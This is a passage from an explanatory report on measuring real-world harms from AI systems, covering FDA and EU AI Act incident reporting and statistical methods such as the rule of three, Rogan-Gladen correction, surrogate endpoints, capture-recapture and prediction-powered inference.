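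The true rate could also rise for reasons other than the AI. Surgeons may have used the newer system for harder operations, or more of them may have been new to it. To test whether the AI was responsible, researchers would need to compare similar operations with and without it. In a single case, if the hospital had kept the recordings and scans, investigators could check whether the surgeon's screen showed the instrument where it actually was in the patient's head.

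Integra is therefore right that the reports alone cannot establish a cause, but they also cannot rule out the device as the cause. Such a large rise is a good reason to collect better data.

Totals for all AI devices are even harder to interpret. Ground News reports that Reuters found at least 1,401 reports about products on an FDA list of 1,357 AI devices, and that at least 115 of them mentioned problems with software or algorithms. That is about 8%, but it is not the share of incidents that AI caused, because a software problem may have nothing to do with the AI, and a report that mentions only a surgeon's mistake may leave out the wrong prediction that led to it.

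### The FDA's questions about real-world performance

The FDA has asked the public for ideas on monitoring AI devices after they go on sale. Its request, *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World* (2025), focuses on how to detect and manage *performance drift*, a change in how well a device works over time. For example, a model might get worse because a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating older patients.

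In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the FDA asked for comments on performance measures, evaluation methods, data sources, what should trigger a response, and how people interact with the software. The FDA accepted comments until December 1, 2025. It stressed that the document did not express any proposed or final requirements, so manufacturers have no new duties.

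Monitoring of this kind could find the wrong predictions that incident reports miss, but only if hospitals compare the predictions with what later happened to patients. A cheaper system that watches for changes in a model's inputs and outputs would detect a new scanner or a sudden increase in alerts. It would not detect a model that had missed 15% of fractures since its first day, because the model's inputs and outputs would not have changed.

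For a device like TruDi, hospitals would have to record complications, the total number of operations, and which version of the software the surgeon used. The FDA could then calculate the rates missing from the table above, although it would still need to compare similar patients before blaming the AI.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems, mainly the companies that develop them, must report serious incidents to the national authorities that supervise the market. High-risk systems include many of those used in medicine and hiring.

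Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 Serious Incident Reporting* summarizes the definition of a serious incident. The incident or malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four results:

- a death or serious damage to someone's health
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a violation of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious damage to property or the environment.

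The definition of a serious incident includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly. If a doctor withholds treatment because of the software's wrong prediction and the patient dies, the death still falls under the definition, even though the doctor made the decision. The definition also covers violations of fundamental rights, so a discriminatory hiring tool can cause a serious incident without physically injuring anyone.

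Article 73 still depends on someone noticing the harm. As adopted in 2024, it requires a provider to report an incident once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. Employers and hospitals that use a high-risk system must alert the provider if they have reason to think it poses a risk, but an employer may not know that its tool is rejecting one group unfairly. Rejected applicants are no better able to find out than those in New York.

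The EU AI Act page gives August 2, 2026, as the start date for Article 73, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates, even if it formally applies already.

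The 2024 text also limits what medical device providers must report under Article 73 to violations of fundamental rights, because EU medical device rules already require reports of deaths and serious injuries. The table compares what the two approaches could capture.

| Harm | Monitoring of real-world performance | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician follows a wrong prediction | Yes, if hospitals compare predictions with later diagnoses | Usually not for medical devices, whose injuries come under separate rules |
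| A patient suffers an injury in AI-assisted surgery | Yes, if hospitals record complications and all operations | Usually not, for the same reason |
| A hiring tool discriminates against a group | No, because the FDA's plans concern medical devices | Yes, if the provider learns of it and it violates fundamental rights |
| A hiring tool rejects a good candidate for an arbitrary reason | No | Usually not, unless the reason amounts to discrimination |

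Regulators could make incident reports much more informative by also requiring companies to disclose how often customers use each system. They could then calculate the rate of reports and use a small random sample of uses to estimate how far it falls below the rate of harm. Suppose reviewers examined 1,000 randomly chosen operations and found ten serious injuries, only two of which anyone had reported. The regulator could roughly estimate that reports capture a fifth of serious injuries, and would know that a device with few reports is not necessarily safe.

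## Which failures each measurement design can detect

Experts who review a random sample of cases can find harms that nobody reported. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) tested this in 14 Dutch hospitals. Reviewers checked 5,375 patient records and found 498 adverse events, which are injuries caused by medical care rather than by the patient's illness. Patients and staff had reported only 18 of these (3.6%) through complaints, legal claims or incident reports. But a sample of that size would probably miss an injury that affects one patient in 100,000, whereas a single report might reveal it.

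The table compares nine designs. "Yes" means a well-run study of that type normally detects the failure, and "sometimes" means it does so only under some conditions, such as a long enough follow-up. A wrong label is a poor proxy, such as cost used to measure medical need. Silent victims are people who are harmed but do not complain, often because they are unaware of the harm.

| Design | Wrong label | Harm to a subgroup | Failure in human use | Delayed harm | Silent victims | Rare severe harm |
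|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | No | Sometimes | No | No | No | Sometimes |
| Retrospective validation | Sometimes | Yes | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| User experiment | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A/B test | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | No |
| Randomized trial with outcomes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Audit sample | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | No |
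| Survey | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Usage logs | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Passive reporting | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Sometimes |

A benchmark cannot reveal that its own answer key measures the wrong thing. Testers can include rare emergencies on purpose, as they did with ChatGPT Health. Such a test shows whether a system can fail, but not how often it fails in ordinary use.

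Retrospective validation exposes a wrong label only if evaluators have a second measure to compare it with, such as the count of chronic conditions in the care management study. Old records include patients who never complained, but they do not show what would have happened to people the system turned away, such as refused borrowers, if it had accepted them.

In the British chatbot experiment, the researchers scored every participant's answers, so mistakes counted even when participants did not notice them. An A/B test usually involves far more people but, as with Bing, detects only what the company logs. Randomized trials that measure outcomes avoid this problem, but they miss any harm that appears after the follow-up ends.

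Auditing a sample of cases can show how common a failure is when complaints cannot. The federal audit of Medicare Advantage estimated the share of wrongful denials from only 247 cases, after appeal figures had left that share almost entirely unknown. Surveys reach people who would never complain, but someone who still believes a chatbot's false answer may report being satisfied.

Companies often use logs mainly to check that a system is running. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that standard monitoring tracks error rates, response times and availability, so a chatbot that promptly gives wrong answers passes all three checks. The paper classifies 53% of the public incidents it could verify as silent failures. The share among all incidents may be higher, because a failure that nobody notices never becomes public.

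### Harms too rare for a trial

If each case independently has a probability p of harm, the chance of seeing no harm in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the *rule of three*, if an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper 95% confidence limit for its rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications, and it works well for more than about 30 cases. A hospital that has used a tool on 300 patients without a serious injury can rule out an injury rate above 1%, but not a rate of 0.5%. ChatGPT Health made no errors in 128 responses to textbook emergencies. Even if these had been 128 separate emergencies, an error rate of 2.3% would still have been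 possible.

The same equation gives the number of cases that evaluators need for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harm. For a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000

One case seldom shows whether the system was responsible. Suppose 1 in 10,000 people suffers the harm without the system and 2 in 10,000 suffer it with the system. The usual formula for the size of each group in a trial is:

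n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.0002, each group needs about 235,000 people. Researchers would then expect about 24 harms in the group without the system and 47 in the group with it. The Swedish mammography trial was less than a quarter of that size. For a rise from 1% to 2%, about 2,300 people per group would be enough.

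Researchers can avoid such enormous trials by running a *case-control study*, which compares people who have suffered the harm with similar people who have not. Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, cite one which suggested that calcium channel blockers, a type of blood pressure drug, might increase the risk of a heart attack. Researchers could similarly check whether people in hospital with a first psychosis had used chatbots more than other people of the same age. But early psychosis may itself lead people to use chatbots, which would make chatbots look more dangerous than they are.

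### Automated searches for rare harms

A company with millions of conversations can use software to search for harmful ones. Suppose 0.1% of 100,000 conversations are harmful, and the software flags 90% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

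Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are right, or about 8%. A company that published the share of conversations that were flagged as its rate of harm would report 1.1%, about 11 times the true rate.

The *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which dates from 1978, adjusts for the software's errors. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, the flagged share is a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

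flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this recovers the right answer:

(0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001, or 0.1%

However, the company has to know the specificity almost exactly. The next table shows the result if it assumes a slightly different value.

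| Assumed specificity | Estimated rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | −0.01% |
| 99.0% | 0.10% |
| 99.1% | 0.21% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the specificity either doubles the estimate or makes it negative. Errors in the sensitivity matter much less. Mistaking a sensitivity of 90% for 80% would raise the estimate only to 0.11%. To measure a specificity of 99% to within a tenth of a point, the company would need people to label about 38,000 harmless conversations.

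Evaluators rarely have that many labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to software that checks whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the specificity estimate used three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 94 labels for estimating specificity and set any negative result to zero. This avoids an impossible figure, but a zero produced this way does not show that there were no cases.

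The correction also fails when the software flags nothing, as happened with one batch of conversations in *Catching One in Five* (2026). If software misses most harmful conversations, the lack of flags is poor evidence that a batch contains none.

To estimate the rate of harm, a company could have people review all the flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest. In the example, reviewers would find 90 harmful conversations among the 1,089 flagged. If they also read 3,000 unflagged conversations, they would probably find no harmful ones. By the rule of three, at most 0.1% of all unflagged conversations, or about 99, would then be harmful. The company could therefore put the total between 90 and about 190 without assuming a specificity.

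### When a surrogate can replace an outcome

Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem with *surrogate endpoints*, early measures that a trial uses in place of the outcome that matters to patients, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming note in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that trials with outcomes such as survival need substantial resources, which gives researchers a strong incentive to look for quicker measures.

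In one well-known failure, doctors hoped to save lives by suppressing irregular heartbeats, because people who had them after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. The FDA approved three drugs that suppressed the irregular heartbeats, for use in patients with life-threatening or severe symptoms. According to Fleming and DeMets, more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took the drugs, although nobody had tested whether they reduced deaths.

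The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in patients with mild symptoms or none. The researchers first checked that one of the drugs suppressed a patient's irregular heartbeats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo (3.0%) (*Preliminary report*, 1989). The researchers stopped testing these two drugs. The final count was 63 deaths on the drugs and 26 on a placebo. The third drug, moricizine, later turned out to increase deaths too.

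The drugs had improved the surrogate in every patient who entered the comparison. Fleming and DeMets suggest several explanations for such failures. The surrogate may be a sign of the disease and not a cause of death, or the disease may kill in other ways that the treatment does not affect. They consider it even more likely that the treatment has unexpected effects unrelated to the surrogate.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test than correlation. Besides predicting the outcome, the surrogate must capture the whole effect of the treatment on it. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell them nothing more about the outcome:

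P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

The resolution rate fails this test in the earlier example of a shop that hides the button for reaching a person. When the button was easy to find, the chatbot helped 490 of the 700 customers whose conversations counted as resolved, or 70%. After the shop hid the button, the chatbot helped 490 of 900, or 54%. A "resolved" conversation was then less likely to mean that the customer had been helped, so the shop could not use the resolution rate to choose between the two versions.

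Even a perfect correlation with the outcome of interest does not make a measure a valid surrogate for it. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) demonstrates this with graphs, but an example with invented numbers can also show it. Suppose a drug reduces the number of people with adenomas in the bowel.

| | People with adenomas, per 1,000 | Share who develop cancer | Cancers per 1,000 |
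|---|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| With the drug | 150 | 16% | 24 |

Within each group, cancers rise in exact proportion to adenomas. But the drug reduces adenomas and increases cancers, because it prevents harmless growths and makes dangerous ones more common. Researchers who counted only adenomas in a trial would recommend the drug.

Prentice's criterion is hard to apply. Researchers can check it only in studies that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and those studies have to be large to rule out a small remaining effect of the treatment. The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe later methods that compare many trials to test whether treatments with a larger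 effect on the surrogate also had a larger effect on the outcome.

Technology companies can do this more easily than drug makers because they run so many experiments. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe a team at Meta that had to wait at least 60 days to learn how an experiment affected revenue after unpaid bills. The team built a model to predict the final figure at once, and the researchers compared its predictions with the results of 22 past experiments. Individual predictions were poor, but the predicted effect of a change had the same direction as the real effect in 23 of 27 comparisons. Meta now uses the model to decide whether a change helps, and waits for the final figures when it needs to know by how much. (The researchers altered the published numbers to protect confidential data but say that the overall pattern is unchanged.)

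A surrogate that works for one kind of change may fail for another. Statins lower cholesterol and reduce heart attacks and deaths. Combined hormone therapy after menopause also lowers cholesterol, but a randomized trial found that it increased heart disease. Meta's past experiments are therefore a good guide to similar changes, but a weaker guide to changes its teams have never tried.

### Estimating unseen cases from two lists

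When two organizations collect reports of the same harm, the overlap between their lists can indicate how many cases both missed. This method, *capture-recapture*, comes from ecology, where researchers catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch are marked.

Rey, Gras and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method*, used it to count kidney injuries caused by drugs at a French hospital over six months. A search of hospital records found 445 cases, and doctors and others had reported 36 to the national drug safety database. The two lists shared 27 cases. Since the hospital search had found 27 of the 36 reported cases, or 75%, the researchers assumed that it had found about 75% of all cases:

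445 ÷ 0.75 = 593 cases

The two lists together contained 454 different cases, so about 139 were on neither. Safety reports had captured about 6% of the total.

This calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a case's presence on one list does not affect its chance of being on the other. In the French study, 53% of the reported injuries were of the most severe grade, compared with 18% of those found only in the hospital's records. If severe cases are also easier to find in the records, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

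The error can be large. Suppose a chatbot harms 1,000 people, 200 severely and 800 mildly. A regulator and a consumer group each hear independently from half of the people harmed severely and 5% of those harmed mildly.

| | Severe | Mild | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number of cases | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| On the regulator's list | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| On the consumer group's list | 100 | 40 | 140 |
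| On both lists | 50 | 2 | 52 |
| Capture-recapture estimate | 200 | 800 | 377 |

Combining all the cases gives 140 × 140 ÷ 52 = 377, little more than a third of the true number. Separate calculations for severe and mild cases give the right total, but only if the lists record severity and nothing else makes some cases easier to find. The estimate can also be too high, because the overlap will be too small if people who complain to the regulator see no need to contact the consumer group. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because two are not enough to check whether they are independent.

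Public lists of AI incidents are poorly suited to the method. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database contained 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor contained 9,218, but the two define incidents slightly differently. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that incident databases depend on media coverage. Incidents that attract many journalists will tend to appear on both lists, so an estimate of the total based on the overlap would be too low. A job applicant who never learns that software rejected her has almost no chance of appearing on either list.

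### Correcting a proxy with a small sample

A company can also combine a cheap measure of every case with the true outcomes of a few. This is *prediction-powered inference*, and its simplest form adds a correction to the proxy:

estimate = proxy for all cases + (true outcome in the sample − proxy in the sample)

Suppose AI software grades all 10,000 of a shop's customer conversations in a month and judges that the chatbot helped 70% of the customers. The shop then follows up 400 customers chosen at random. The software had judged that 68% of these 400 got help, but only 60% did. The combined estimate is:

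70% + (60% − 68%) = 62%

The combined estimate is more precise than the 60% from the shop's sample alone. If the software misjudged 10% of the 400 conversations, the combined estimate's margin of error is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the sample alone. To get the same precision without the software, the shop would have had to follow up about 940 customers. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls this number the effective sample size.

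The software can be biased, because the sample measures its bias, but it must agree with the true outcome fairly often, or the correction will add more noise than the proxy removes. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that gives a less informative proxy less weight, so that with the right weight the result is at least as precise as the sample alone. The number of true outcomes still limits what evaluators can learn. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who treat predictions as true outcomes will plan studies that are too small. For a harm that affects 0.1% of customers, a random sample of 400 would probably contain no cases, so the correction would be of little use.

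The sample also has to represent the whole population being measured. Darmon and colleagues describe an attempt to estimate how common scams were on a messaging platform. Expert reviewers had labelled about 42,000 accounts, but most came from a queue that contained a disproportionate number of suspicious accounts. Of the labelled accounts, 31.9% were scams. When the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of accounts that the queue had left out, the estimate fell to 3.0%.

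They tested three proxies for the experts' judgement, one based on a larger human review and two on language models. All three had seemed to work well on the suspicious accounts. After the reweighting, the proxies caught only 17% to 32% of scams, and Meta rejected them. Prediction-powered inference would not have solved the problem. When applied to the human review without reweighting, it gave a scam rate of 10.7%, more than three times the reweighted figure.

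The 3.0% is uncertain too, because it depends heavily on a few accounts from underrepresented groups. A new random sample of accounts would be more reliable than any adjustment to the old one. In one of the other five uses that Darmon and colleagues describe, Meta rejected every candidate proxy, which kept it from using biased data to train a model that personalizes advertisements. The researchers work at Meta and were presenting their own software, but the rejections are some evidence that a company can check its proxies before it relies on them.

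### The cost of waiting for outcomes

Developers may replace an AI system before a study of its effects is finished. Epic released a second version of its sepsis model the year after the main study of the first one appeared. The British chatbot experiment tested models from 2024 and appeared in 2026. Both studies revealed problems that later evaluators could look for, but they could not show how well the newer systems worked.

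Delaying a useful system also harms people. Suppose a new tool has an 80% chance of saving 20 lives a year across a group of hospitals and a 20% chance of causing 50 deaths a year. On average it would save six lives a year (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 50). The hospitals can use it for all patients immediately, or use it for a random half of patients for two years and then keep it only if it works. The table shows the expected number of lives saved, assuming the trial's result is correct.

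| Years until another tool replaces it | Everyone at once | Two-year trial first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 18 | 22 |
| 10 | 60 | 134 |

The trial is worth much more if the hospitals use the tool for ten years, but it does more harm than good if they replace it after two. A faster trial would help, as would a trial of something that outlasts a single version, such as a rule that a nurse must check every alert within an hour. In all three cases, the hospitals save no one by rejecting the tool without testing it.

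People can also apply evidence of harm too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts that CAST justified a warning for patients with damaged hearts after a heart attack, but argues that doctors wrongly extended it to people with different heart conditions. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* adds that many patients instead received other drugs that had their own toxic effects. A hospital could make a similar mistake by giving up all sepsis alerts because one performed badly.

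### When a proxy is the reasonable choice

A proxy is often good enough when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. A shop that uses resolution rates to decide which help article to rewrite first loses little if it picks the wrong one. Proxies are also useful for choosing which of many versions to test properly. Fleming and DeMets accept surrogate endpoints for this purpose in early drug trials, but want final trials to measure the true outcome unless researchers have rigorously validated the surrogate.

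When an outcome is too rare or too slow to appear for any practical study to measure, the best option is a proxy closer to that outcome, as interval cancers were in the Swedish mammography trial.

A company that relies on a proxy for years should keep checking it against the true outcomes of a small random sample, especially after changing the system. The checks matter most when developers train a model on the proxy, as with thumbs-up clicks, or when someone's pay depends on it, as with averted Medicare spending.
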